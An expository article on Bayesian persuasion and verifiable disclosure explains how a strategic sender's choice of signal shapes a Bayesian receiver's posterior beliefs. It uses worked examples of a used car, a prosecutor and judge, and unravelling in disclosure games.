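# Why Strategic Disclosure Can Push a Receiver Toward Extreme Beliefs

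## What does it mean for a message to push someone toward an extreme belief?

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies what people tell each other when their interests differ. A sender has or controls information that a receiver needs for a decision, and the receiver knows that the sender has his own reasons for sharing or withholding it. The sender might be a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, or a school awarding grades that employers will read. The theory grew out of a handful of papers from the 1970s and early 1980s. Kamenica and Gentzkow took it in a new direction in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), asking whether a sender can gain by choosing what a rational receiver will learn, even when the receiver knows exactly why he chose it.

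Such a receiver often forms a strong belief, even though one might expect her to discount whatever she hears and end up lukewarm. She can become nearly certain of something, or her belief can vary widely depending on which message arrives. Two receivers with similar initial beliefs can also end up with very different ones. All of this can happen even when receivers aren't gullible.

### A car, a buyer and a seller

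Suppose a woman is thinking of buying an old car and cares only about whether its gearbox is sound or worn, which she cannot see. This unknown fact is the *state*. One in ten cars of this model and age has a sound gearbox, so before the seller tells her anything, she believes the gearbox is sound with probability 0.1. This is her *prior*. After she learns something from him, she revises this probability, and the result is her *posterior*. She is the receiver, and he is the sender, who wants her posterior to be high. A posterior near 0 or 1 is an *extreme belief*.

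In this literature, a *signal* is the whole rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. For example, a garage inspection that passes 90% of sound gearboxes and 20% of worn ones is a signal. If 100 of 1,000 cars have sound gearboxes, 90 sound cars and 180 worn ones pass. A third of the cars that pass are sound, so a buyer who hears "pass" raises her probability that the gearbox is sound from 0.1 to 0.33. Only 10 of the 730 cars that fail are sound, so hearing "fail" lowers her probability to about 0.014. This is Bayes' rule, and a receiver who follows it is Bayesian.

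The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) give a quicker way to do this calculation. The odds after a message equal the odds before it, times the ratio of the message's probabilities in the two states. Here the odds of a sound gearbox start at 1 to 9, and a pass is 4.5 times as likely from a sound gearbox as from a worn one, so the odds become 1 to 2. To push someone to an extreme belief, a message usually has to be much more likely in one state than in the other. Bringing the buyer to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, would take a message 81 times as likely from a sound gearbox as from a worn one.

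The seller can communicate in three ways. Under *commitment*, he chooses an inspection in advance, and the buyer knows which one he chose and sees the result whatever it is. Under *verifiable disclosure*, he has a folder of service records and can show or withhold any page but cannot forge one. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) expresses this as a requirement that every message be true. Under *cheap talk*, he tells her that the gearbox is fine, which costs him nothing and which nobody can check.

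Kamenica (2019) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that a school with a publicly known grading policy has in effect committed to a signal, so commitment is less artificial than it sounds, even if it sounds the most artificial of these. Other cases, such as online reviews, fall between types. Reviewers can stay silent, as in verifiable disclosure, but some fake reviews get through even though platforms work hard to remove them.

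Under the last two kinds, the seller publishes no rule, so the buyer has to infer what sort of seller would show her this page, or no page, and he has to anticipate what she will infer. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, together with the buyer's beliefs, in which each party does the best they can given the other's strategy and the buyer's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule doesn't apply to messages the seller never sends in equilibrium, because it would mean dividing by their probability, which is zero. The theorist has to specify separately what the buyer believes after those messages, and under verifiable disclosure those beliefs cannot put any weight on states that the evidence rules out. All three cases therefore involve a signal. Under commitment the seller announces it, and otherwise it consists of whatever evidence he happens to hold and his strategy for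 showing it or talking about it.

### Dispersion, divergence and polarised disclosure

*Polarisation*, the usual term for what follows, is too broad. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of the word and argue that, for any two, one can occur without the other. Two of them, slightly adapted, matter most here.

*Dispersion* is how widely one receiver's posterior varies across the messages that she might get. The buyer will end up at 0.33 or at 0.014 after the garage inspection, and a better inspection would send her further in both directions. *Divergence* is how far apart the posteriors of two receivers are. Suppose two buyers with the same prior read the same report and know the same things about the garage. Their posteriors agree after every possible result, so divergence is zero, however dispersed each buyer's belief may be. To get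 divergence, something has to differ between them: the prior, the message, or their understanding of the signal. (Bramson and colleagues' own dispersion describes the spread of opinion in a population at one moment. The two notions roughly coincide if a thousand buyers each inspect a different car.)

A *polarised disclosure rule* describes what the sender shows, but does not determine what the receiver ends up believing. *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure* (Bénabou and Vellodi, 2025) models customers who try a product and then decide whether to review it. In equilibrium, they do not review an intermediate range of experiences, so the public reviews over-represent extreme ones.

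A reader of such a record need not hold extreme beliefs. For example, a restaurant might deserve one to five stars, each equally likely, and a diner who knows the true number might post it only if it is one or five. A reader who finds a review then knows the true number. One who finds nothing infers two, three or four stars and expects three. Although every review is extreme, the reader's estimates vary less than they would if the diner always posted, with a variance of 1.6 instead of 2.0.

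### Why posteriors average to the prior

A sender who faces a single Bayesian receiver has one constraint, which is that the receiver's possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the messages that lead to them, must average to the receiver's prior. For the garage inspection, this average is 0.27 × 1/3 + 0.73 × 1/73 = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1.

The proof is short. Write $p$ for the prior that the gearbox is sound, $\pi(m \mid \text{sound})$ for the probability of message $m$ when it is, and $\lambda(m)$ for the overall probability of $m$. By Bayes' rule the posterior after $m$ is $p\,\pi(m \mid \text{sound})/\lambda(m)$. Multiply by $\lambda(m)$ and add up over all messages:

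$$\sum_m \lambda(m)\cdot\frac{p\,\pi(m \mid \text{sound})}{\lambda(m)} = p\sum_m \pi(m \mid \text{sound}) = p.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all messages in a given state sum to one. Intuitively, a buyer who expected to be more optimistic tomorrow would already have reason to be more optimistic today.

Economists call a set of posteriors with their probabilities *Bayes-plausible* when it averages to the prior. The less obvious half of the result is the converse: for every Bayes-plausible set, some signal produces it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the recipe. To get a particular posterior with a particular probability, send the corresponding message in each state with probability

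$$\pi(m \mid \text{state}) = \frac{\text{posterior of the state after } m \times \lambda(m)}{\text{prior of the state}}.$$

Suppose the seller wants the buyer to end up with a belief of 0.82 a tenth of the time and 0.02 otherwise. This is possible because the average, 0.082 + 0.018 = 0.1, equals the prior. He can do it with an inspection that passes 82% of sound gearboxes and 2% of worn ones. Of 1,000 cars, 82 sound and 18 worn ones pass, so the buyer's belief after a pass is 0.82. The other 18 sound and 882 worn ones fail, so the belief after a fail is 0.02.

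This result is called the *splitting lemma*. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) traces it to work by David Blackwell in 1951 and by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) describes choosing a signal as choosing a *split* of the prior into posteriors, which fits the name.

A seller who can commit to a signal can choose any split that satisfies the averaging constraint. The constraint also applies under verifiable disclosure and cheap talk, but there he can only use a signal that he would still want to carry out once he knows the facts, which rules out many splits.

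The constraint applies to the average belief over both states, from the point of view of someone who does not know which one holds. Within a single state, the average belief can differ from the prior. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2023) uses a conversion in which the probability of a posterior in a given state equals its overall probability times the posterior's weight on that state, divided by the prior's weight on it. For worn cars, the 82%/2% inspection yields a posterior of 0.82 with probability 0.02 and a posterior of 0.02 with probability 0.98. The buyer's average belief in a sound gearbox is then 0.036, well below the prior of 0.1.

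Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that a Bayesian's belief in the true state never falls on average, though it can still fall most of the time. In their example, Alice assigns probability 0.1 to a die being loaded so that a five comes up with probability 1/5. If the die really is loaded, 80% of the time a single throw shows another number and her belief drops to 0.0964. A five raises it to about 0.118, so her average belief after the throw is 0.10064, slightly above 0.1.

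### How often an extreme belief can arise

Suppose the seller wants the buyer to be at least 90% sure that the gearbox is sound. Call the target $q$, and let $P$ be the total probability of messages that take her to $q$ or beyond. Those messages contribute at least $qP$ to the average posterior, and the rest cannot contribute less than zero. The average is $p$, so $qP \le p$, and therefore

$$P \le \frac{p}{q}.$$

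With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$, the cap is 1/9, so no inspection, folder of records or speech can make this buyer 90% sure more than one time in nine.

It is also possible to work out how often she would be both that sure and wrong. Bayesian beliefs are calibrated: among all the cases in which she is 90% sure, the gearbox is sound in 90%. So the probability that she is at 0.9 or above and the gearbox is worn is at most 0.1 × 1/9, or 1/90. Worn gearboxes make up nine tenths of all cars, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1/81. When the gearbox is worn, then, she reaches 0.9 at most about 1.2% of the time. The general formula is

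$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

An inspection that passes every sound gearbox and one worn gearbox in 81 reaches both limits exactly.

| Prior | Most often she can reach 0.9 | The same, when the state is false | Most often she can reach 0.99 | The same, when the state is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 1.2% | 10.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 33.3% | 4.8% | 30.3% | 0.43% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 1.0% |

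Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 hardly changes how often a sender can reach it, but it cuts the false cases about tenfold. The cap mainly limits beliefs that run against the prior. A buyer who starts out 10% sure that the gearbox is sound can, up to 91% of the time, end up 99% sure that it is worn.

The bound on false confidence is older than the persuasion literature. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, re-derives it from a 1963 paper by D. Kerridge and stresses that it holds no matter when one stops collecting evidence. If a seller with a worn gearbox kept ordering inspections and showed the buyer every result, he would make her 90% confident that the gearbox is sound at most 1.2% of the time, even if he never stopped. If he can drop the bad results, the bound still holds as long as she correctly allows for the missing ones, but it does not protect a buyer who takes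 the selected results at face value.

The 1/9 cap applies to real frequencies only if one gearbox in ten really is sound, but the 1.2% cap holds even if her prior is badly off, as long as she knows how likely each message is in each state.

### Silence and full disclosure as benchmarks

Whether a sender's strategy makes beliefs extreme depends on what we compare it with. One natural benchmark is *silence*, under which the posterior always equals the prior. The other is *full disclosure*, under which every message reveals the state, so the posterior is always 0 or 1.

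With two states, full disclosure gives the greatest dispersion possible. Let $\mu$ be the buyer's posterior. Any number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the average of $\mu^2$ cannot exceed the average of $\mu$, which is $p$. The variance of the posterior is the average of $\mu^2$ minus $p^2$, and hence

$$\text{Var}(\mu) \le p - p^2 = p(1-p),$$

with equality only if $\mu$ is always 0 or 1. For the car the ceiling is 0.09. The first inspection (90% and 20%) gives a variance of 0.020 and the second (82% and 2%) gives 0.058.

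This result does not depend on using variance to measure dispersion. Liang explains that every signal is a *garbling*, or noisier version, of the signal that reveals the state. Someone who knew the gearbox's condition could reproduce any garage's reports by choosing among them at random with the right probabilities. By a theorem of Blackwell's, adding such noise never makes posteriors more dispersed. Two imperfect inspections cannot always be ranked this way, but every inspection falls between silence and full disclosure. Strategic disclosure to one Bayesian receiver can therefore disperse her beliefs more than silence would, but never more than full disclosure would.

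Counting how often a belief reaches a threshold at one end is different from measuring dispersion. Full disclosure makes the buyer at least 90% sure that the gearbox is sound one time in ten, while an inspection that also passes one worn gearbox in 81 does so one time in nine. If the threshold is 50%, the seller can get the buyer to reach it at most one time in five, twice as often as under full disclosure. This advantage over full disclosure shrinks to zero as the threshold approaches certainty. At modest thresholds it is large enough that, in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who chooses the investigation that a judge will see wins more convictions than there are guilty defendants.

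The analysis changes slightly when the state is a quantity, such as the distance the gearbox will last, and the receiver cares about her best estimate of it. Liang gives the variance of her estimate as the prior variance minus the average variance that remains after the message. Full disclosure leaves no uncertainty, so it again maximizes the variance of her estimate.

Averaging to the prior mean, though, no longer guarantees that some signal can produce a distribution of estimates. *Not Strassen's theorem* (2026) calls a distribution *feasible* when some signal induces it. If a gearbox is equally likely to last any distance up to 100,000 km, estimates of 0 and 100,000 km, each half the time, average to the correct 50,000. But no signal can produce them, because hardly any gearbox lasts exactly 0 or exactly 100,000 km. A signal that tells the buyer which half of the range her gearbox falls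 in produces estimates of 25,000 or 75,000 km.

These ceilings all apply to a single receiver. Two receivers who share a prior do not diverge under silence, which leaves both at that prior, or under full disclosure, which takes both to the truth. Any gap a sender opens between their beliefs therefore exceeds both benchmarks, although Arieli and colleagues note that he cannot always leave one at 0 and the other at 1.

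## Why does a sender bound to a test leave the receiver certain of bad news?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor faces a judge who must convict or acquit. She gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever her probability of guilt is at least 0.5. He gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant did it. Both start from a prior of 0.3. The prosecutor then chooses an investigation: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. (Real law comes fairly close. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court held that withholding material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will happily report the rest.)

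Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time, but the prosecutor can double that. Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent. His best investigation reports "guilty" for all 300 guilty defendants and 300 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 400. When the judge hears "guilty," her posterior probability of guilt is 0.5, so she convicts. Her posterior falls to 0 when she hears "innocent," because no guilty defendant gets that report. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get convictions. She makes as many mistakes as if she had acquitted everyone.

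An "innocent" report, which is bad news for the prosecutor, leaves the judge certain because her certainty does him no extra harm. She acquits whether she thinks the probability of guilt is 0.4 or 0. But if the investigation reports a guilty defendant as "guilty" rather than "innocent", the prosecutor gains that conviction, and "guilty" reports become credible enough for the judge to convict one more innocent defendant too. So he has the investigation report every guilty defendant as "guilty", and the judge can be certain that anyone reported as "innocent" is innocent.

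### The concave closure

Kamenica and Gentzkow turn this into a method that works for any payoffs. They first plot the sender's payoff as a function $\hat v(\mu)$ of the receiver's posterior $\mu$, given what she will do at each belief. For the prosecutor, this is a step function that equals 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards.

Any two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior, represent two posteriors and their payoffs, and the splitting lemma guarantees that some signal produces those posteriors. The probabilities that average the posteriors to the prior also average the payoffs, so the sender's expected payoff from that signal is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two points. An investigation that reveals the truth corresponds to the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), whose height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a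 height of 0.6 there, the greatest height any such line reaches at the prior.

Doing this for every prior traces out the *concave closure* $V$, the smallest concave function that never falls below $\hat v$. In this example, $V(\mu) = 2\mu$ up to 0.5 and $V(\mu) = 1$ after that. The value of $V$ at the prior $p$ is the most the sender can get, and the points where the line touches $\hat v$ are the posteriors he should produce. He gains from persuasion exactly when $V(p) > \hat v(p)$, which for the prosecutor means any prior between 0 and 0.5.

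No signal, even one with more than two messages, can produce a conviction with probability above 0.6. The judge's posterior beliefs must average to the prior of 0.3, so they can reach 0.5 at most 0.3/0.5 of the time. Any signal that ever leaves the judge with a belief other than 0 or 0.5 produces convictions strictly less often. A posterior of 0.1, for example, uses up part of that average without producing a conviction, so the judge can reach 0.5 less often.

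The answer usually doesn't depend on an indifferent judge choosing to convict. If the prosecutor has the investigation report "guilty" for 299 innocent defendants instead of 300, the judge's posterior after "guilty" rises just above 0.5, and the prosecutor loses one conviction in 600. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that, with finitely many states and actions, a small change like this works whenever each action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best one at some belief. This condition holds for almost all payoffs.

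In their counterexample, a judge who convicts can impose life in prison or death, which she considers equivalent. The prosecutor gets 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a death sentence, and the prior is 0.25. If the judge breaks ties in his favor, he again splits her belief between 0 and 0.5. If she breaks them against him, the same investigation gives him an expected payoff of −0.5. Raising her belief above 0.5 doesn't help, because she is still indifferent between the sentences. His best choice is then to reveal nothing, which leaves her belief at 0.25.

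### Certain on one side, undecided on the other

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features of the example are general. Their Proposition 4 concerns the sender's *worst action*, the one he likes least in every state. If an optimal signal leads the receiver to take this action, she is certain that it is right, so her posterior puts no weight on any state in which she would prefer another.

Suppose that after some message the receiver takes the action that is worst for the sender, while still giving some weight to a state in which another action would be better for her. The sender could split this message in two, with one message announcing that state and the other covering everything else. After the announcement, she does something he prefers. After the other message, he is no worse off, because she was already taking his worst action. So he gains from the split, and the original signal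 was not optimal.

Proposition 5 covers beliefs that leave every state possible, like the judge's 0.5. When there are finitely many actions and the sender benefits from persuasion, an optimal signal only produces such a belief at a point where the receiver is indifferent between two actions. Suppose instead that the judge's posterior after "guilty" were 0.6, with 300 guilty and 200 innocent defendants in the pile. She would strictly prefer to convict, so the prosecutor could add some more innocent defendants without changing her verdict. The general argument is the same: nudge the belief towards the prior, so little that the receiver's action stays the same, and the sender can then send that message more often. (Kamenica and Gentzkow need one extra assumption, which excludes coincidences where the sender is himself exactly indifferent.)

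In *Bayesian Persuasion Web Appendix*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2010) combine the two results for a sender whose payoff always moves in one direction as the belief rises. Apart from ties, he leaves the receiver with the worst belief, from his point of view, at which she will still take the action she takes. That belief is certainty of innocence for an acquittal and a 0.5 probability of guilt for a conviction. They also prove that no other way of communicating can give a sender more than commitment does, so a prosecutor who could not bind himself to report would do no better.

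With more than two states, a receiver can be certain of the right action without being certain of the state. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a car dealer decides how much a test drive will reveal about how well a car suits a customer. Suppose the match is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she buys if she expects it to be at least 0.75. The dealer does best with a test drive that reveals only whether the match is above 0.5. If it is, she expects a match of 0.75 and buys. Otherwise she is certain that she shouldn't buy, though the match could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Half of customers buy, compared with a quarter if the test drive revealed everything.

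Proposition 4 also doesn't cover signals that never lead to the worst action. Suppose that the judge can acquit, convict on a minor charge if her belief is at least 0.4, or convict on a major charge if it is at least 0.8, and that these are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the prosecutor. If the prior is 0.2, his best signal moves her belief to either 0 or 0.4, so she is again sometimes certain of innocence. But if the prior is 0.5, the highest line above it joins the payoffs at 0.4 and 0.8. He produces those beliefs with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and she never gets near certainty of guilt or innocence. So the certainty of bad news depends on the receiver starting out inclined towards the action the sender likes least.

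### A more demanding judge

Now let the judge convict only if her probability of guilt is at least $t$, where $t$ is above the prior $p$. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) a threshold of this kind measures both the receiver's caution and the difficulty of the sender's task. The highest line now runs from (0, 0) to ($t$, 1), so the posteriors are 0 and $t$. For them to average to $p$, the posterior $t$ must have probability $p/t$. The average of $\mu^2$ is then $(p/t)\,t^2 = pt$, and

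$$\text{Var}(\mu) = pt - p^2 = p(t-p).$$

This is a special case of a formula that Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, use for any two posteriors $a$ and $b$ on either side of the prior, whose variance is $(p-a)(b-p)$. With a prior of 0.3 the results are:

| Threshold $t$ | Judge certain of innocence | Judge convicts | Innocent defendants convicted | Variance of belief |
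|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 14% | 86% | 80% | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 43% | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 57% | 43% | 18% | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 5% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.21 |

A more demanding judge ends up with more dispersed beliefs. Her belief after good news has to be higher, and because her beliefs average to the prior, she must also hear bad news more often. Her belief after bad news is 0 however strict she is, but a judge whose threshold is barely above the prior will hardly ever hear bad news. The stricter judge is also better informed, since the lenient judge's report is a garbling of hers.

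With a threshold of 0.5, the variance of the judge's belief is 0.06, less than a third of the 0.21 under full disclosure. She is certain of innocence in only 40% of cases, compared with 70% under full disclosure. She is certain only when the news is bad for the prosecutor, because his test gives some innocent defendants the same result as the guilty ones.

For a fixed threshold, the variance $p(t-p)$ is largest when the prior is half the threshold. A judge with a threshold of 0.5 has the most dispersed beliefs if her prior is 0.25. The variance falls to zero as her prior approaches 0.5, because the prosecutor then needs to tell her less.

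### Convex and concave payoffs

The prosecutor's payoff is a step function of the receiver's belief. For senders whose payoff changes gradually with that belief, the best signal depends on the shape of $\hat v$. If $\hat v$ is strictly convex (curving upwards), the line segment between any two points on its graph lies above the graph. The sender therefore gains by splitting any uncertain belief further, so full disclosure is uniquely best. If $\hat v$ is strictly concave, these segments lie below the graph, and revealing nothing is uniquely best. If $\hat v$ is a straight line, all signals are equally good.

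Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician. The state $\omega$, between 0 and 1, is the best policy for society, and the politician will choose whatever she expects $\omega$ to be. The lobbyist wants the policy $\alpha\omega + (1-\alpha)\omega^*$, where $\omega^*$ is a pet policy above 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight that he gives to the truth. He loses the square of the distance between the policy he wants and the one he gets. Multiplying this out, and dropping terms whose average is the same for every signal, leaves

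$$(2\alpha - 1)\,(E[\omega])^2,$$

where $E[\omega]$ is the politician's estimate. This is convex if $\alpha$ is above one half and concave if it is below. So the lobbyist either commissions a study that reveals everything or commissions none, and how extreme his pet policy is makes no difference.

Industry-funded studies, however, often seem to favour the industry that paid for them. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if such studies benefit the lobbyist, it is probably because the audience is not fully rational, the lobbyist can distort the results afterwards, or his payoff has a different shape. The last explanation is plausible, since a lobbyist facing a politician who can only vote yes or no would be in the prosecutor's position.

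S-shaped payoffs lie between these cases and arise when the sender addresses many receivers, or one whose threshold he doesn't know. Suppose that receivers' thresholds cluster around 0.5, so that a share $3\mu^2 - 2\mu^3$ of them accept his proposal at belief $\mu$. This is one of the distributions that Lukyanov and Safaryan study. The steepest line from the origin that touches this curve meets it at 0.75. With a prior of 0.3, the sender therefore produces a belief of 0 with probability 0.6 and a belief of 0.75 with probability 0.4. The variance of the belief is 0.135, more than twice what it is when everyone's threshold is exactly 0.5. Bad news still brings certainty, because the curve bends upwards near 0. But after good news, most receivers are no longer indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that Proposition 5 can fail in this way when the receiver has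 private information.

Even with two states, bad news may not leave the receiver certain if tests are expensive. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, the sender pays $\kappa$ times the variance of the belief that his test produces. With a threshold of 0.5, a prior of 0.3 and receivers who cannot check anything themselves, the posteriors are still 0 and 0.5 as long as $\kappa$ is at most 4. Between 4 and 25, the belief after bad news rises to $0.5 - 1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. At $\kappa = 9$ it is 1/6, and receivers accept 40% of the time instead of 60%. From 25 upwards the sender doesn't test at all. Making receivers certain instead of nearly certain wins him only a few extra acceptances, which aren't worth the added cost when $\kappa$ is high enough. If receivers can pay to find out the truth, certainty fails at a lower $\kappa$, because a receiver who still has some doubt after bad news may check,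 discover that the state is good, and accept.

### When there are many states

Making the judge certain of innocence does the prosecutor no more harm than any other belief in guilt below 0.5, because the judge acquits either way. Many senders, however, do worse with every drop in the receiver's belief. An investor who becomes a little more pessimistic, for example, invests a little less. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2025) studies a receiver who chooses an action on a continuous scale and wants a higher one when the state is higher, while the sender always wants the action to be as high as possible.

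The first step is to prove that the sender never needs a message that leaves more than two states possible. Suppose a message leaves the receiver thinking that the state is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and she acts on her average estimate, 0.5. The sender could replace it with two messages, "it is 0.5" and "it is 0 or 1, equally likely", and she would still act on 0.5 after either one. The proof requires the receiver's expected payoff to have a single peak as she varies her action. Kolotilin and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. A ruler has three castles, one of them undefended, and an enemy can attack any two. If the ruler's message narrows the possibilities to two castles, the enemy is certain to win, but if the ruler says nothing, the enemy wins only two times in three.

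The sender must then solve a matching problem by choosing which states to pair and in what proportions. Full disclosure, where he pairs no states, is best if and only if he never gains by pooling any two states in any proportion. The opposite extreme is *negative assortative disclosure*, which pairs the lowest state with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on inwards, until a single middle state is left to disclose. The receiver's possible beliefs then range from the safest, where she knows the state, to the riskiest, where she knows only that it is either the lowest or the highest.

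Kolotilin and colleagues prove that this is optimal under two conditions. The sender must want more widely separated pairs to lead to higher actions, and for any two states there must be some proportion in which he strictly prefers to pool them. The first condition rules out pairs that partly overlap, such as 0.1 with 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.9. Pairs also cannot lie side by side, such as 0.1 with 0.3 and 0.6 with 0.9. The states inside each pair would have to be paired with one another, closer and closer together, until the sender disclosed one state inside each pair on its own. Under the second condition, he could then gain by pooling those two states. So of any two pairs, one must lie inside the other.

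In one of their illustrations, the sender discloses only the state 1/3 and pairs up the others, so that the receiver puts a weight of 2/3 on the higher state in each pair. If all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely, 0 is paired with 1, and 1/6 with 2/3. A receiver who acts on her average estimate chooses 2/3 after the message "0 or 1" and 1/3 when she learns that the state is 1/3. She therefore takes her highest action even when the state is 0, the worst possible. Her estimates vary between 1/3 and 2/3, with a variance of about 0.009, compared with 0.083 under full disclosure. After the message "0 or 1", her belief puts all its weight on the two ends of the range, but her estimate stays moderate.

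In a 2023 draft of *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky solve one case exactly. States run from $1/e$ (about 0.37) to $e$ (about 2.72), and the density at $x$ is $1/(2x)$. The receiver's action is her average estimate of the state. The sender's payoff is this action divided by the true state, so he cares most about raising it when the state is low. The unique optimum pairs each state $x$ with $1/x$ in equal proportions and discloses only the state 1. If the state is 0.5 or 2, for instance, the receiver learns only that it is one of the two and chooses 1.25. The sender's average payoff is about 1.41, compared with 1.38 with no disclosure and exactly 1 with full disclosure.

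Proposition 4 holds only vacuously here. The worst action for the sender is $1/e$, which the receiver would take only if she were sure of the lowest state, and the sender never lets her be sure of it. The lowest action she does take is 1, at the single disclosed state, which has probability zero.

Goldstein and Leitner earlier found a similar pattern in bank stress tests, where a regulator pools the weakest of the banks it wants funded with the strongest banks. Kolotilin and colleagues doubt that a real regulator could design such a test. They suggest studying senders who may group only neighbouring states, as a school does when it gives the same grade to all marks between 70 and 80. For payoffs like those in the solved example, such a sender would do best to reveal nothing, and the receiver would keep her prior.

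## What happens when the sender can show or hide evidence at will?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report whatever his investigation finds. A car seller who can withhold pages of his service records, but not forge them, has more freedom. In the simplest models, the buyer still ends up knowing everything the seller knows, so the seller can't leave him mildly optimistic by showing the good pages and hiding the bad ones.

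### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. He can print any true statement on the label, or leave it blank. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can conclude that a box with a blank label is empty.

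The argument also works if we start with no seller labelling his boxes. Suppose every number is equally likely, so buyers expect 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 would gain by labelling their boxes. Once they do, the unlabelled boxes hold 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 start labelling theirs, and the average drops to about 12. This continues until only the empty boxes have no label. Economists call this *unravelling*.

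*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result for a salesman who earns more commission the more a customer buys. The customer buys more when her estimate of the quality is higher. In equilibrium, her estimate is never lower than the salesman's data justify, because if it were, he would show her the data. But her estimates and the estimates that the data justify must both average to the prior mean, so her estimate must always equal the one that the data justify.

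The customer doesn't need any experience with the salesman to reason this way. She only has to ask who would find it worthwhile to stay silent, although how far real customers do this is an empirical question. But Milgrom has to rule out an equilibrium in which she ignores every report and the salesman therefore has no reason to make an informative one. He does this by requiring her to act in her own interest after any report, even one she didn't expect.

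Unravelling depends on strong assumptions. Proof must cost nothing, false statements must be impossible, and the salesman must gain from every rise in the customer's estimate. She must also know what evidence he has, though not what it shows. In Milgrom's model, she knows how many pieces of data he has and can check his claim to have reported them all. Milgrom also considers a customer who can only take in, say, three of ten test results. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows her the best three, and she assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three.

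Unravelling ends in full disclosure, so it spreads the customer's estimates as widely as any communication can. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the variance of her estimate is 1/12, or about 0.083. The salesman may not want this if, for example, his payoff is the square root of her estimate. If he could commit to a policy before learning the quality, he would disclose nothing and get about 0.71, compared with an average of 0.67 under full disclosure. But he can't commit to silence. She knows that he would prove a high quality if he could, so she counts his silence against him.

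Buyers' beliefs stay at the prior if quality is too costly to prove but anyone can see when the product breaks down. Grossman shows that a monopolist then offers a full warranty whatever the quality of his product, if buyers are risk-averse and cannot affect the chance of a breakdown. Buyers learn nothing about quality from the offer, but they don't need to because the warranty fully covers them against a breakdown.

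### When the sender may have nothing to show

The customer can treat silence as an admission only if she is sure the salesman has evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops this assumption to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move a firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the model further. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) explain that managers with bad news get the "benefit of doubt" because investors cannot tell them apart from managers with no news.

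Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its manager has evidence of the exact value with probability $q$. Investors know $q$, but they don't know whether he has evidence, and he cannot prove that he has none. He wants their estimate to be as high as possible. If they estimate the value at $t$ when he is silent, he shows any evidence of a value above $t$ and hides the rest.

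Investors who hear nothing therefore face two possibilities. With probability $1-q$ the manager has no evidence, and the value is 0.5 on average. With probability $qt$ he is hiding a value below $t$, which is $t/2$ on average. Their estimate must be the weighted average of the two:

$$t = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + qt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + qt}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

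If he has evidence half the time, $t$ is about 0.41, so he hides every value below that, and investors who hear nothing estimate $t$. If he has evidence 90% of the time, $t$ falls to about 0.24. As $q$ approaches 1, $t$ goes to zero and unravelling returns.

| Chance that he has evidence | Hides values below (also the estimate after silence) | How often he is silent | Variance of the estimate | Variance if he showed all his evidence |
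|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 89% | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 45% | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 0.064 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.083 |

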